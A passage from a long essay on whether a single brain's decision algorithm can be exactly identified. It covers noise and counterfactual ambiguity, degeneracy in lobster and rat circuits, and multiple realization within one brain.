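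A criterion that uses "most" has a deeper problem, because someone has to decide how much weight each possible situation gets, including situations that never arise. A state might lead to tea in most of the situations that Ana typically meets but not in most physically possible situations. Putnam had objected that counterfactuals (claims about what would have happened) rely on a vague notion of similarity between possible situations. Chalmers replied that his own conditionals don't, because they cover every situation in which the system is in the state, however similar or dissimilar to the actual one. That reply doesn't work if the conditionals cover only most situations. Chalmers expects that probabilistic automata would need only "simple changes" to his definition, but a criterion that includes probabilities is different from one that tolerates exceptions.

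### Can a finer description remove the noise?

Perhaps the toy agent only seems random because p1 is too coarse a description. Suppose p1 is a large set of *micro-states*, each of which specifies the position and motion of every molecule in the brain. Suppose also that each micro-state determines the choice, with 90% leading to tea and 10% to coffee. A mapping that assigned formal states to micro-states instead of to p1 as a whole might then be exact.

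A micro-state in p1 that leads to coffee is difficult to map. If the mapping sends it to "favours tea", the rule fails just as before. If the mapping sends it to "favours coffee", the choice is right, but the agent is also supposed to go on favouring coffee, and instead it moves to p2, where most micro-states lead to tea.

A third formal state, "favours tea but is about to slip", would solve the problem for this offer but not the next one. Some micro-states that lead to tea now will lead to a slip next time and others won't, so "favours tea" would still have no certain successor. The only general solution is to group micro-states by everything the agent will do. One group would lead to tea three times and then coffee, another to coffee on the second offer, and so on. There are 1,024 possible sequences for ten offers and more than a million for twenty.

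These transitions are certain, but the groups no longer correspond to anything psychological. Two micro-states could be in different groups only because a particular synapse will fail at the eighth offer in one and not in the other. Ana would feel the same in both, say the same things about tea and have the same reasons for ordering it. A formal state of this kind is in effect a list of her future choices, so it predicts them without explaining them. It would also do badly on Ku's compression criterion, because the algorithm would need a new state for nearly every pattern of slips.

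A finer description helps when the missing variable is psychological. If the agent takes coffee whenever it has slept badly, then "favours tea when rested" is a valid decision state, and adding it removes some of the apparent noise. But an exact mapping would need a psychological variable for every source of variation, including individual ion channels.

Even a complete description of the brain at one moment might not determine its next state, because brains are open systems, continually affected by heat, sound and blood supply. Chalmers makes a similar point against Putnam, who had argued that a system's state and the conditions at its boundary together determine what it does next. Putnam's argument relied on boundary conditions during the next interval, which Chalmers considers little better than stipulating the next state itself. One could count every passing molecule as an input, but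 then the algorithm would no longer describe how a person responds to an offer of tea or coffee.

Very fine descriptions also make it too easy to find mappings. Chalmers imagines a system that records every input it receives and has a dial that stays wherever someone sets it. Since the system is in a different state after each sequence of inputs, one can group those states to match any finite-state automaton with the same input-output behavior. A machine of this kind that always prints zero would then count as one that tests whether numbers are prime and prints zero regardless of the result. If every offer leaves some trace in Ana's molecules, a micro-level description of her brain could allow similar groupings. Chalmers doubts that an objective line between natural and unnatural states could rule them out. He instead requires algorithms whose states have several independent components.

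### Can noise count as a hidden input?

The most promising way to keep the mapping exact is to leave the decision states unchanged and treat the noise as part of the input. Pearl models causation in general this way in *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, the opening chapter of his book *Causality*. Each variable in his models depends on its direct causes and a hidden term, U, which stands for everything the model omits. The rules are deterministic, and all the randomness comes from not knowing U.

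For the toy agent, U could be a whole number from 0 to 9, drawn at random for each offer with equal probability. The rule for "favours tea" becomes "take tea unless U is 0, take coffee if it is, and favour tea afterwards either way". All four lines of the check now hold for every value of U, and "favours tea" keeps its ordinary meaning. The algorithm treats the ion channels, which are inside the agent's head, like a random draw from outside. Ku could easily adopt this reply because she already represents brains with Pearl-style causal models.

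Pearl prefers deterministic functions partly because they are more general. Many different functions can reproduce any given set of probabilities, and except in some pathological cases the number is infinite. This is a problem for anyone who needs a single algorithm.

Suppose a café recommends a new tea to Ana by saying either "nine in ten customers like it" (framing 0) or "one in ten customers dislike it" (framing 1). Her choice is 1 if she orders the tea and 0 if she doesn't, and U is a fair coin flip that gives 0 or 1. Her choice could follow the rule "choice = U" or the rule "choice = framing XOR U", where XOR gives 1 if exactly one of the two values is 1.

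| Framing | U | Choice if choice = U | Choice if choice = framing XOR U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | declines | declines |
| 0 | 1 | orders | orders |
| 1 | 0 | declines | orders |
| 1 | 1 | orders | declines |

Under either rule, Ana orders the tea half the time with each framing, so no experiment that only controls the framing could show which rule is correct, however many times the café repeated it. But suppose she hears framing 1 and orders the tea. If the first rule is correct, U was 1, and she would also have ordered the tea with framing 0. If the second is correct, U was 0, and she would have declined it with framing 0.

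In Pearl's original example, a medical trial, half the patients die in both the treated and untreated groups. In one model the treatment affects nobody, and in the other it affects everybody, killing half the patients and saving the rest. *Causal Inference* (2025) gives a more familiar example in which someone offers you $10,000 for guessing a coin flip. Your chances are the same whether you guess heads or tails. But if you guessed heads and lost, guessing tails would have won you $10,000. You know this because you can see the coin, whereas in the café example the equivalent of the coin is hidden in Ana's brain.

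The problem does not depend on the coins being fair. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves that the results of every possible intervention almost never determine all the counterfactuals. Here "almost never" means that a causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. A noiseless mechanism is one exception. If the framing always determined Ana's choice, every model that matched her behaviour under intervention would also imply the same choice for her had the framing been different.

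With a little noise, the rules that fit Ana's choices disagree little overall but a lot on the occasions when she does something unusual. Suppose she orders the tea 90% of the time under either framing. Depending on the rule, the framing could make a difference on anywhere from 0% to 20% of occasions. If she orders it 99% of the time, the maximum falls to 2%. But on an occasion when she declines, some rules still imply that she would certainly have ordered the tea under the other framing, while others imply that she would certainly have declined it.

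If U is a real feature of the brain, there are ways to settle the question. Pearl notes that counterfactuals have testable consequences when the mechanism behind them persists. If U were a lasting trait of Ana's, the café could try the other framing the next day and see whether she switched. This wouldn't work for noise that changes from moment to moment. But if U stood for the state of certain ion channels, a complete causal model of her brain would include that state and show how it combined with the framing to produce her choice. Bareinboim and colleagues accept that anyone who knows the mechanisms can work out the counterfactuals from them.

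The ambiguity is therefore most serious if some of the randomness is irreducible. U then doesn't correspond to anything in the brain before the choice, so even a complete causal model wouldn't favour one rule over the other. Some statisticians dismiss counterfactuals that no experiment can test as metaphysical, and they could say that the two rules are different ways of writing the same probabilities. Pearl replies that ordinary, legal and scientific language is full of counterfactuals, so they must mean something. If he is right, the rules describe very different people, since the framing never sways one Ana and always sways the other. Ku's criteria would probably favour "choice = U", because it is shorter and makes Ana look more rational, but these reasons for preferring a description would apply equally to a brain in which the framing mattered every time.

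## How different can neural circuits be and still produce the same behaviour?

Even if every neuron in a brain were perfectly reliable, an observer would still struggle to work out the brain's algorithm from its behaviour, because living things often have several ways of getting the same result. Bernard (2023), in *Brain's Best Kept Secret*, gives the genetic code as the classic example, since several different codons (three-letter sequences) can specify the same amino acid. Similarly, neural circuits that produce the same behaviour can differ in their parts or in the computation they carry out.

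### Degeneracy and redundancy

Tononi, Sporns and Edelman (1999), in *Measures of degeneracy and redundancy in biological networks*, define degeneracy as the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function, whereas redundancy involves identical elements. Two identical lifts in a building are redundant, while a lift and a staircase are degenerate. Either pair will normally get you to the third floor, but a power cut stops both lifts and leaves the stairs usable.

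Paclet and Duprat (2026), in *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy*, point out that no two groups of motor neurons are identical, so a purely structural definition of degeneracy would make almost everything degenerate. Tononi and colleagues instead measured degeneracy and redundancy by the effect that elements have on an output.

Their measures use mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Mutual information can't show what causes what, so Tononi and colleagues inject random noise into some of the elements and calculate how much information those elements then share with the output. Redundancy adds up the information that each element shares with the output on its own, and subtracts the information that all the elements share with it together:

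R = Σᵢ MI(Xᵢ; O) − MI(X; O)

Here X is the whole set of elements, Xᵢ is one of them, O is the output, and MI is mutual information under injected noise. If four elements each carry one bit about the output but together carry only one bit, R is 3.

Degeneracy involves groups of every size. For each size k, from one element up to all n, it takes the average information from a group of that size and subtracts the amount the group would carry if information grew in proportion to size. It then adds up these differences:

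D = Σₖ [average MI(Xᵏ; O) − (k/n) × MI(X; O)]

A hypothetical system of four elements that move levers shows how the measures differ. The output is the positions of the levers, and one unit of information is enough to specify the position of one lever.

| Arrangement | Information from 1, 2, 3 and 4 elements | R | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each element moves its own lever | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 0 |
| All four move one lever in the same way | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
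| All four move the same two levers, each in different proportions | 1, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 |

In the last arrangement, any two elements can set both levers to any position, yet no two elements do the same thing. D is meant to pick out this combination of overlap and difference. Exact copies still score 1.5, so D distinguishes them from this arrangement only by degree. (Paclet and Duprat write that the terms cancel entirely for a fully redundant system, but they don't in this example.) The gap widens in larger systems. Ten copies that move one lever score 4.5, while ten elements that share five levers score 12.5 if any five of the elements can control all the levers.

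D is hard to use in practice because the number of possible groups is so large. Albert, DasGupta and colleagues (2011), in *A New Computationally Efficient Measure of Topological Redundancy*, note that a network of 100 elements has more than 10³⁰. D can also mislead. Kocaoglu and Alexander (2022), in *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks*, simulated networks of on-off switches and found that cutting connections made them look more degenerate. They suspected that this was caused by isolated switches, whose activity never changed. When they gave every switch a small chance of flipping at random, cutting connections lowered D, as expected.

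The result also depends on how finely one describes the system. Paclet and Duprat discuss a neuron with four inputs, taken from a review by Albantakis and colleagues, who call the inputs redundant if each is strong enough to make the neuron fire. If the inputs are weaker and differ in strength, so that only certain combinations work, Albantakis and colleagues call those combinations degenerate. Only the synapses differ between the two cases, so someone who counted only the cell bodies as structure would call the inputs redundant both times.

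D applies to the elements of a single system. Neuroscientists also use "degeneracy" for two whole circuits, perhaps in different animals, that do the same thing with different parts.

### Twenty million model circuits

Much of the evidence about whole circuits comes from the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of neurons that controls the stomach in crabs and lobsters. One of its outputs is the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of neurons fire bursts of spikes in a fixed order. The ganglion is well suited to studying how precisely a circuit's parts must be set, because it has few neurons and researchers know how they are connected.

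Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) answered the question by simulating 20,250,000 versions of the circuit. They reduced it to three model neurons, a pacemaker and two followers called LP and PY, with seven synapses between them. They chose five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY from a library of almost 1.7 million model neurons. The versions had different numbers of ion channels, but each behaved like a real neuron of its type. Four of the synapses could take five strengths and the other three could take six, from no effect to strong enough to hold the receiving neuron's voltage almost fixed. This gave 150 combinations of neurons and 135,000 combinations of synapse strengths, and they simulated every pairing of the two.

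About 20% of the circuits (4,047,375) produced bursts in the right order with a gap in the right place. Prinz and colleagues then applied a much stricter test, based on recordings of the rhythm from 99 lobsters. A circuit passed if 15 features of its rhythm, such as the length of each burst and the delays between bursts, all fell within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average. 452,516 circuits passed, or 2.2% of the total.

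The circuits that passed had little else in common. All 150 combinations of neurons appeared among them, and six of the seven synapses took every strength from zero to the maximum. The seventh, from LP to PY, was almost always weak. It was stronger than 3 nanosiemens, on a scale that went up to 100, in just 0.1% of the circuits that passed. The same synapse is weak in real animals.

Measuring the rhythm more precisely would not have narrowed down the possible circuits much. Prinz and colleagues picked three of the successful circuits, with fast, medium and slow rhythms, and for each one looked for others that differed from it by less than 10% on every feature. They found 534, 633 and 207 matches. Within each group, most synapses still ranged in strength from zero to the maximum. The rhythm did give some information about the pacemaker, since the three groups used different versions of it.

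A simulation can show which circuits would work, but not which ones lobsters have. In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich question whether databases of models are suited to determining how real circuits are built. There is some direct evidence from animals, though, as Prinz and colleagues cite experiments in which the density of a given ion channel in the same identifiable neuron varied severalfold between animals. Later models agree with those of Prinz and colleagues. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* describes a set of pyloric circuit models that all fire in the same order, although 7 of the 15 parameters spanned more than 94% of their allowed range.

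If animals do differ this much, averaging across them is risky. Bernard compares it to averaging the answers of a faulty machine for finding the square root of 4, which sometimes returns about 2 and sometimes about −2. The average is close to 0, which isn't a square root of 4. Similarly, a circuit built from the average properties of a hundred lobsters might not produce the rhythm that each of them produces.

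### Does the wiring determine the activity?

The lobster models suggest that a map of every connection in an individual brain (a connectome) would not be enough to predict how that brain behaves. All 20 million circuits had the same basic wiring diagram, apart from synapses set to zero, yet 98% of them failed the strict test.

Adding the strength of each connection would not be enough either. Prinz and colleagues show five circuits with identical synapse strengths but different neurons. One produced a rhythm with the right order and timing. In another, LP fired continuously while the other two neurons were silent. A complete model of such a circuit therefore needs the properties of the neurons, including how many channels of each type they have.

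Ku's proposal assumes a complete causal model of the brain, which would include these properties. But a connectome, even one labelled with synapse strengths, would not be such a model.

### Differences that appear only under stress

*Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* calls the hidden differences between circuits with similar outputs "cryptic". A circuit has many more adjustable parameters than its output has features, so many different settings will produce the same output. Disturbing the circuits can expose these differences. For example, injecting current into one neuron of a rhythmic circuit shifts the timing of the others, and the size of the shift shows how strongly the neurons are connected.

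A crab's body is as warm as the sea around it, so temperature is a natural disturbance to its neural circuits. *Coupling between fast and slow oscillator circuits in Cancer borealis is temperature-compensated* reports that the circuit for the pyloric rhythm works reliably from 7°C to 25°C. But in an experiment by Haddad and Marder, which Bernard describes, the rhythm stayed stable as the temperature rose in some animals and not in others. The slower gastric mill rhythm, which drives chewing, also varies between animals. In one crab's ganglion, it came and went at low and high temperatures and was much more irregular in between. In another's, it held up considerably less well at high temperatures. Recordings at only one temperature would have missed these differences.

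Paclet and Duprat describe a more controlled 2021 test by Powell and colleagues. Researchers can start the gastric mill rhythm by stimulating a particular neuron or applying a peptide, a small signalling molecule. The two methods produce comparable rhythms but recruit different neurons. When Powell and colleagues added a hormone, the rhythms diverged. They then manipulated the neurons' currents artificially and found that the hormone acted on the same current in the same neuron in both cases, so the difference had to come from the rest of the mechanism. A signal from a sensory neuron, by contrast, affected both rhythms similarly.

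From this, Paclet and Duprat conclude that a circuit is degenerate only relative to a chosen output and a chosen disturbance, much as salt is soluble only relative to a particular liquid. The choice of output can also change whether a circuit counts as degenerate. They cite a model of the spinal circuit that controls an elbow. When its designers removed the feedback from sensors of muscle tension, the model still made smooth movements, although they were slower and covered a smaller range. But the three-part pattern of muscle activity typical of fast movements never appeared. The reduced circuit can therefore do part of the full circuit's job if the output is the movement, but not if it is the pattern of muscle activity.

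This matters for the exact criterion, which requires an algorithm's rules to hold for every input. If the hormone is an input, the two gastric mill mechanisms cannot share a formal state, because they respond differently to it. If the hormone is a background condition, like an adequate supply of oxygen, one formal state can cover both. Fixing the boundary of the system in advance, including which signals count as inputs, therefore settles some disputes about whether two circuits run the same algorithm, but the choice of boundary still has to be justified.

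### Rats that solve one task in different ways

Producing a stomach rhythm involves no decision, and the circuits that make decisions may not vary as much. *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* (Pagan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) tested this in rats.

On each trial, a rat heard a cue and then 1.3 seconds of randomly timed sound pulses. Each pulse came from the left or the right and was either high or low in pitch. In the location context, the rat had to turn towards the side with more pulses, whatever their pitch. In the frequency context, it had to turn right if there were more high pulses and left if there were more low ones, wherever they came from. The same sounds could therefore require opposite responses. Most rats needed two to five months of training, after which they could switch rules within four trials of a change in context. Pagan and colleagues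 report choices from 20 trained rats, each with more than 120,000 trials.

They also recorded from 3,495 neurons in the frontal cortex of seven rats. They treated the activity of all the neurons at each moment as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. As a rat listened, the point moved along a nearly straight line, and its position on that line predicted which way the rat would turn. The line ran in almost the same direction in both contexts.

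The theory that Pagan and colleagues built on this can be pictured as a marble in a groove. The marble's position along the groove represents the evidence so far. Between pulses it stays where it is, so the rat doesn't forget. A pulse can push the marble along the groove or up its side. A marble pushed up the side rolls back down, and if the side slants, it ends up further along than it started. The final movement is *along + slant × sideways*. A network can solve the task only if a pulse has more effect when it is relevant than when it isn't. Pagan and colleagues proved that, given their assumptions about the groove, every network that does this uses some mix of three mechanisms.

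| Mechanism | Relevant pulse | Irrelevant pulse | When the difference appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct input modulation: the push along the groove changes | along 1, sideways 0, slant 0: moves 1 | along 0, sideways 0, slant 0: moves 0 | At once |
| Indirect input modulation: the sideways push changes | along 0, sideways 1, slant 1: moves 1 | along 0, sideways 0, slant 1: moves 0 | Gradually |
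| Selection vector modulation: the slant changes | along 0, sideways 1, slant 1: moves 1 | along 0, sideways 1, slant 0: moves 0 | Gradually |

These are the simplest numbers that work, and a real network could combine all three mechanisms. The mechanisms also differ in where the switch between contexts can happen. If the slant changes, the switch must happen inside the decision-making region, because the slant is a property of that region's dynamics, but if the push changes, the switch could happen earlier, for instance in areas that process sound.

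Pagan and colleagues found that the difference between relevant and irrelevant pulses appeared much faster in some rats' brains than in others, although all the rats did the task well.

The theory also predicts that the difference between mechanisms shows in behaviour. If a rat uses one of the gradual mechanisms, a pulse that arrives just before it commits to a choice has about the same effect whether or not the pulse is relevant, because the marble has no time to roll back down. If a rat uses the immediate mechanism, relevant pulses have the same advantage over irrelevant ones whenever they arrive. Pagan and colleagues estimated how each rat weighted early and late pulses and compared this with its neural activity. They used pulses from the first half of the sound for the neural measure and from the second half for the behavioural one, so that shared quirks of the data couldn't produce a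 match. The correlation was −0.73, in the direction the theory predicts. It rests on only 14 data points (two features for each of seven rats), but it links two quite different kinds of measurement.

Pagan and colleagues' method separates the immediate mechanism from the gradual ones, but it cannot tell the two gradual ones apart because no one can observe the slant directly. They also note that circuits could implement the same mix of mechanisms in multiple ways. The variety they found is therefore probably a lower bound.

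### What trained networks leave out

Neuroscientists often study tasks like this by training a recurrent neural network, an artificial network whose units feed back into one another. They adjust its connections until it performs the task, then examine how it does so. Mante and colleagues had done this for a similar task that monkeys performed. They found that their trained networks changed the slant, and they suggested that brains might do the same.

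Pagan and colleagues trained 1,000 networks from different random starting points, and most ended up close to the pure form of that mechanism. But the researchers could also use the theory to build networks by hand with any mix of mechanisms they liked. Whatever the mix, these networks performed the task well and produced average neural activity that looked like the animals'. The trained networks were similar because the training method favoured one solution, though the other solutions would have fitted the data equally well.

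A network's design can also limit the options. In one class of very simple networks, the connections cannot change the slant, so every network of that class that solves the task must change the push. Someone who trained only these networks would reach the opposite conclusion from Mante and colleagues, and their results would be just as consistent across networks.

Training models to copy a person's choices may not reveal the person's decision algorithm. Even if a thousand such models converge on one algorithm, that is weak evidence that the person uses it, because the models may all share a bias that the person's brain doesn't have.

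Better recordings can narrow the range of possibilities, but only if they measure something that differs between them. Averaging neural activity over trials with similar sounds could not distinguish between the mixes, even with thousands of neurons. Tracking the response to individual pulses could distinguish them, and this was possible because the experimenters knew exactly when each pulse occurred. Similarly, in the lobster models, requiring a closer match to the rhythm removed most of the circuits but left most synapses free to take any strength. Measuring the neurons' own properties, or testing the circuits under other conditions, would constrain them in ways that more data on the same output cannot.

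### Different parts or a different algorithm?

Under the exact criterion, two circuits that behave alike run the same algorithm only if each can be mapped onto that algorithm and the mapping also holds for inputs the circuit hasn't received yet.

The lobster models have different parts but run the same algorithm, at least if the algorithm is a simple one. "The pacemaker bursts, then LP, then PY, then repeat" describes all 452,516 successful circuits, whatever their synapses. An algorithm that also specified responses to inputs might distinguish them, but Prinz and colleagues simulated each circuit under only one set of conditions. The crabs also ran the same simple algorithm while their rhythms lasted, but those rhythms broke down at different temperatures.

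The two gastric mill mechanisms also share that kind of simple description. They count as different algorithms only if the algorithm has to specify a response to the hormone, and even then they could be two states of one larger algorithm, as "favours tea" and "favours coffee" are in the toy agent.

Pagan's rats are the best evidence here that different algorithms can produce similar behaviour. One rat reduces the effect of an irrelevant pulse as soon as it arrives, while another lets it take effect and cancels it afterwards. The two methods lead to slightly different choices when a pulse comes late. The description "add up the relevant pulses and turn towards the larger total" roughly fits both rats but is not exactly true of either, since irrelevant pulses can still sway a choice. Whether the rats count as alike therefore depends on how coarsely we describe them, as it did for the toy agent.

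These differences between individuals don't stop each brain from having a single algorithm. Two rats can each have one, just as two lobsters each have definite synapses, and Ku's proposal starts from a model of one particular brain. The differences do rule out some shortcuts, such as copying the algorithm from a typical brain or inferring it from choices alone. Variety within a single brain would be a more serious problem, and the rats show a hint of it. How quickly the context changed the effect of a pulse's location in a rat's brain had no apparent relation to how quickly it changed the effect of the pulse's pitch.

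## Does a single brain carry out the same mental function in several ways?

If Ana's brain recognizes a cup of tea one way in the morning and another way in the evening, a mapping made for her alone could hold at one time and fail at the other. Philosophers have debated the general phenomenon, called multiple realization, since the 1960s, and how that debate developed shows why the single brain is the hard case.

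### From one state per species to one person at one moment

Early identity theorists held that each kind of mental state is a kind of brain state. On this view, pain would be a particular type of neural activity. Hilary Putnam objected in 1967 that humans, birds, reptiles and octopuses all seem to feel pain. If the theory were right, these animals would have to share some physical-chemical state that was present exactly when they were in pain, and their nervous systems look too different for that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* describes how Jerry Fodor extended the objection in 1974 to any attempt to reduce psychology to physics. The physical counterpart of "pain" would be a long list of alternative states, and Fodor thought such a list was very unlikely to appear in any physical law.

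David Lewis had already replied to Putnam with an example about lotteries. "There is only one winning number", "the winning number is 03" and "the winning number is 61" seem to contradict each other, but they are consistent if 03 won this week and 61 won last week. In the same way, pain could be one physical state in humans and another in molluscs. Jaegwon Kim generalized this as *local reduction*, in which each type of physical structure has its own law. Under that law, anything with that structure is in a given mental state if and only if it is in a given physical state. Ku's proposal is local in this sense, since she maps one brain at a time.

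Kim admitted that the relevant structures would probably be narrower than species. His critic Terence Horgan suggested in 1993 that a mental state might have very different neural realizers in one person, even at a single moment, though he stressed that nobody knew whether this was so. If it were, Kim's laws would apply only to one person at one time, which is hardly general enough for them to count as laws.

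John Bickle replies that scientists already deal with this kind of variety. The molecules in a jar of gas keep changing arrangement, and countless arrangements have the same temperature. Physicists can still reduce temperature to the motion of molecules because one rule, "take the average kinetic energy", covers every arrangement. So it matters whether a brain's various ways of favouring tea have something like an average in common, or can only be listed one by one.

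### Pathways that can stand in for each other

Some of the evidence comes from people with brain damage. Price and Friston (2002), in *Degeneracy and cognitive anatomy*, compared brain scans of healthy people and patients doing tasks that involve the meaning of words, such as naming pictures. The patients had damage in the areas that were active in the healthy group, but they did the tasks at normal levels. Their scans showed activity in entirely different areas. Price and Friston concluded that none of the areas healthy people use for these tasks is necessary to do them.

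However, this comparison is between different people. A patient's alternative route might have been available before the injury, developed afterwards, or always been the one that patient used. Noppeney, Friston and Price (2004), in *Degenerate neuronal systems sustaining cognitive functions*, separate these possibilities. One brain may contain several systems that can each do the job, either all working together or with some dormant. Alternatively, each person may have only one system, which differs from person to person. Kim's reply deals only with the second case.

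Neither brain scans nor patient studies alone can establish that a brain has several systems that are each sufficient for a task. If two such systems are active in a scan, the scan doesn't show that either would have been enough by itself. If an injury destroys only one of them, the patient may do the task normally, and researchers may never notice that the damaged area had a role. Noppeney and colleagues therefore proposed alternating between the two methods. Researchers would scan healthy people to find candidate areas, then test people in whom one or more of these areas was damaged or temporarily disrupted. If those people could still do the task, researchers would scan them to look for the system that had taken over.

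Counting the systems is also hard, because damage to one area can disable several of them at once. The *order of degeneracy* is the smallest number of areas whose damage impairs performance. If someone could read a word through any of three networks that all pass through area A, damage to A alone would stop them reading, so the order would be one even though there are three ways to read. If two of the networks shared no area, reading would fail only after damage to at least two areas. Losing the ability to read after a small stroke is therefore poor evidence that the healthy brain had only one way of reading.

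Some evidence suggests that a single healthy brain can carry out the same function in several ways. *Context-sensitive computational mechanistic explanation in cognitive neuroscience* (2022) cites findings that people with no brain damage can have multiple neural substrates for reading braille. *A Computational Neural Model for Mapping Degenerate Neural Architectures* (2022) cites experiments in which separate memory systems could complete the same memory task. By contrast, *The Misguided Veneration of Averageness in Clinical Neuroscience* (2023) describes four patterns of brain activity among people who read words aloud and scored equally on a range of verbal tasks. Each pattern belonged to a different group of people, so a separate mapping between brain activity and function for each person would account for them.

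In a 1997 experiment by Jennings and colleagues, the brain areas involved in a task changed within a session. Participants judged whether a word named something living, and they answered by thinking "yes" or "no", clicking a mouse or speaking aloud. If the judgment were a self-contained step, the same areas should have supported it however people answered. The left inferior frontal cortex was active every time, but other areas were active with only one or two of the ways of answering. The scans are consistent with the shared area doing all the judging while the others handle side effects of the different responses. They are also consistent with the shared area being a part that several networks have in common, a possibility that *Neuroscience and the Multiple Realization of Cognitive Functions* (Figdor 2010) raises.

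### Recovery after injury

When a person recovers a function after a stroke, new activity in an undamaged area of the brain doesn't prove that the area has taken over that function. In a review of imaging studies of people who had lost language after a stroke, Price (2005) distinguishes reorganization that sustains recovery from reorganization that doesn't. Recovery also depends on the task, the site of the damage and the time since the stroke.

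People also rarely recover completely. They may speak or move a limb again, but usually less well than before. A more controlled experiment on ferrets found a similar deficit. Researchers rerouted nerve fibres in ferret embryos so that signals from the eyes reached the auditory cortex, which normally handles sound. The animals could see with it but did significantly worse than normal ferrets on vision tests.

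It is then debatable whether the old and new arrangements carry out the same function. If Ana reaches for tea after a stroke but takes twice as long and sometimes knocks it over, a description with only the outputs "takes tea" and "takes coffee" may cover her behaviour before and after, but one that includes speed and accuracy won't. To learn about healthy minds from patients, neuropsychologists have to assume that the same cognitive system survives the injury, minus a part. Figdor calls this the transparency assumption, and researchers have questioned it. If it's false, the stroke replaced one system with another, and each could have its own mapping.

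### The same skill in different neurons

Brains also change without injury. When researchers follow the same neurons in mice for weeks, they often find that the set of neurons active during a familiar task gradually changes while the animal performs as well as before. The extent of this *representational drift* differs between brain areas. Some of it may reflect slow, unrecorded changes in the animal's posture or behaviour, and that part would be another example of a missing variable.

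Drift is a better test of within-brain multiple realization than recovery, because the mouse doesn't get worse at the maze task. The areas that receive the signal must therefore either respond to some overall feature of the activity that drift doesn't change, or adjust as the neurons change. An overall feature would be something like the average in Bickle's gas, and would allow one mapping to last for the animal's life. If the receiving areas adjust instead, the firing of the original neurons doesn't have a fixed meaning, and a mapping would have to include the receiving areas too.

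Figdor also mentions faster changes, in which cells switch between encodings, so the same population can represent things differently from one moment to the next.

### Switching strategies within a session

An animal may also change how it decides, and researchers can detect this from its choices. Mohammadi, Ashwood and Pillow (2025), in *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making*, analysed hundreds of thousands of choices by 37 mice. On each trial, a striped pattern, sometimes very faint, appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse earned water by turning a wheel to report the side. The two sides were equally likely for the first 90 trials of a session. After that, the pattern appeared on one side 80% of the time, and the more likely side switched without warning every 20 to 100 trials.

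The researchers used a *hidden Markov model*, which assumes that the animal is always in one of a few states that nobody can observe directly, and that it moves between states with certain probabilities. Each state has its own rule for choosing. In simplified form, the rule adds up a score and converts it to a probability:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), where score = stimulus weight × contrast + bias

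Contrast is negative if the pattern is on the left. The full rule also includes terms such as the mouse's previous choice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mouse has a stimulus weight of 4 and no bias in one state, and a stimulus weight of 0.5 and a bias of 2 towards the right in another. When a pattern of contrast 0.5 appears on the left, the score is −2 in the first state and 1.75 in the second, so the mouse turns right 12% of the time in the first and 85% in the second. If it spends half its trials in each state, it turns right on about 49% of these trials, and someone who assumed a single strategy would conclude that it could barely see.

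Mohammadi and colleagues found that four states described the mice well. In two "engaged" states, the mice relied heavily on the pattern and had a slight bias to the left or right. In two "disengaged" states, they paid little attention to it and strongly preferred one side. Each state lasted several trials, and a session included several states. Mice could still often choose correctly when disengaged, because they tended to be in the left-biased state when the left side was more likely. A mouse that always turned towards the favoured side would be correct 80% of the time without looking at the screen.

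The switches were partly predictable. A mouse's recent choices and the recent patterns predicted whether it would move between the left-biased and right-biased states. Recent rewards predicted whether it would move between engagement and disengagement, and more reward made disengagement more likely. Mohammadi and colleagues suggest that the mice disengaged because they had drunk enough. If so, some of the switching reflects a change in how much the mouse wants water rather than a second way of pursuing the same preference.

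The number of strategies depends partly on the analyst's choices. Mohammadi and colleagues preferred a model with four states to one with five because it was simpler and easier to interpret, and it predicted held-out choices almost as well as any model they tried. They also selected these 37 mice from 123, keeping animals with at least 30 sessions and few trials without a response.

The states are unlikely to be an accident of one model. *Diurnal rhythms of choice* (June 2026) compared two models of rats' decisions. In one, the rat weighs the evidence in a single step, as above. In the other, it accumulates evidence until it reaches a threshold. For every rat, the states found by the two models overlapped more than expected by chance. But the models predicted the rats' choices about equally well, so the choices could be used to tell when a rat switched states, but not which of the two procedures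 it used in between.

Different strategies may also rely on different parts of the brain. Mohammadi and colleagues cite earlier research in which mice relied on distinct neural circuits in different states. Arousal matters too, and *Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements* (2024) reports switching between performance states in tasks with sounds as well as pictures. A description that includes arousal as a variable might explain some of these switches as ordinary responses to an input.

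### Do these cases count as multiple realization?

Figdor thinks that philosophers needed the neuroscientists' concept of degeneracy, in which different structures perform the same function. Neuroscientists apply it to cognitive functions, whether the different structures are in different people, in one person at different times or in one person at a single time. This makes multiple realization an empirical hypothesis that can be tested with lesion studies and brain scans, without thought experiments about Martians. Figdor doesn't count two copies of the same structure, such as a person's two kidneys, as multiple realization.

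She also considers a stricter test, under which a function is multiply realized only if different structures carry out the same strategy, or the same step of a strategy. People can read a word by recognizing it and retrieving its meaning, or by converting its letters into sounds. If these are different functions, using both is not multiple realization of either. The test is useful here because it distinguishes one algorithm with two realizers from two algorithms that happen to give the same answer.

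Most of the evidence doesn't clearly pass the same-strategy test. Price and Friston's patients named pictures normally but may have used other strategies, and the mice studied with a hidden Markov model clearly did. Drift looks like the best candidate because the strategy stays the same while the set of neurons changes. But Figdor mentions a conservative policy of counting only whole areas and networks as realizers, which would exclude drift within one area. She thinks the same-strategy test may be too strict, and that at least some degenerate systems are very likely to count as multiple realization no matter how researchers tell realizers apart.

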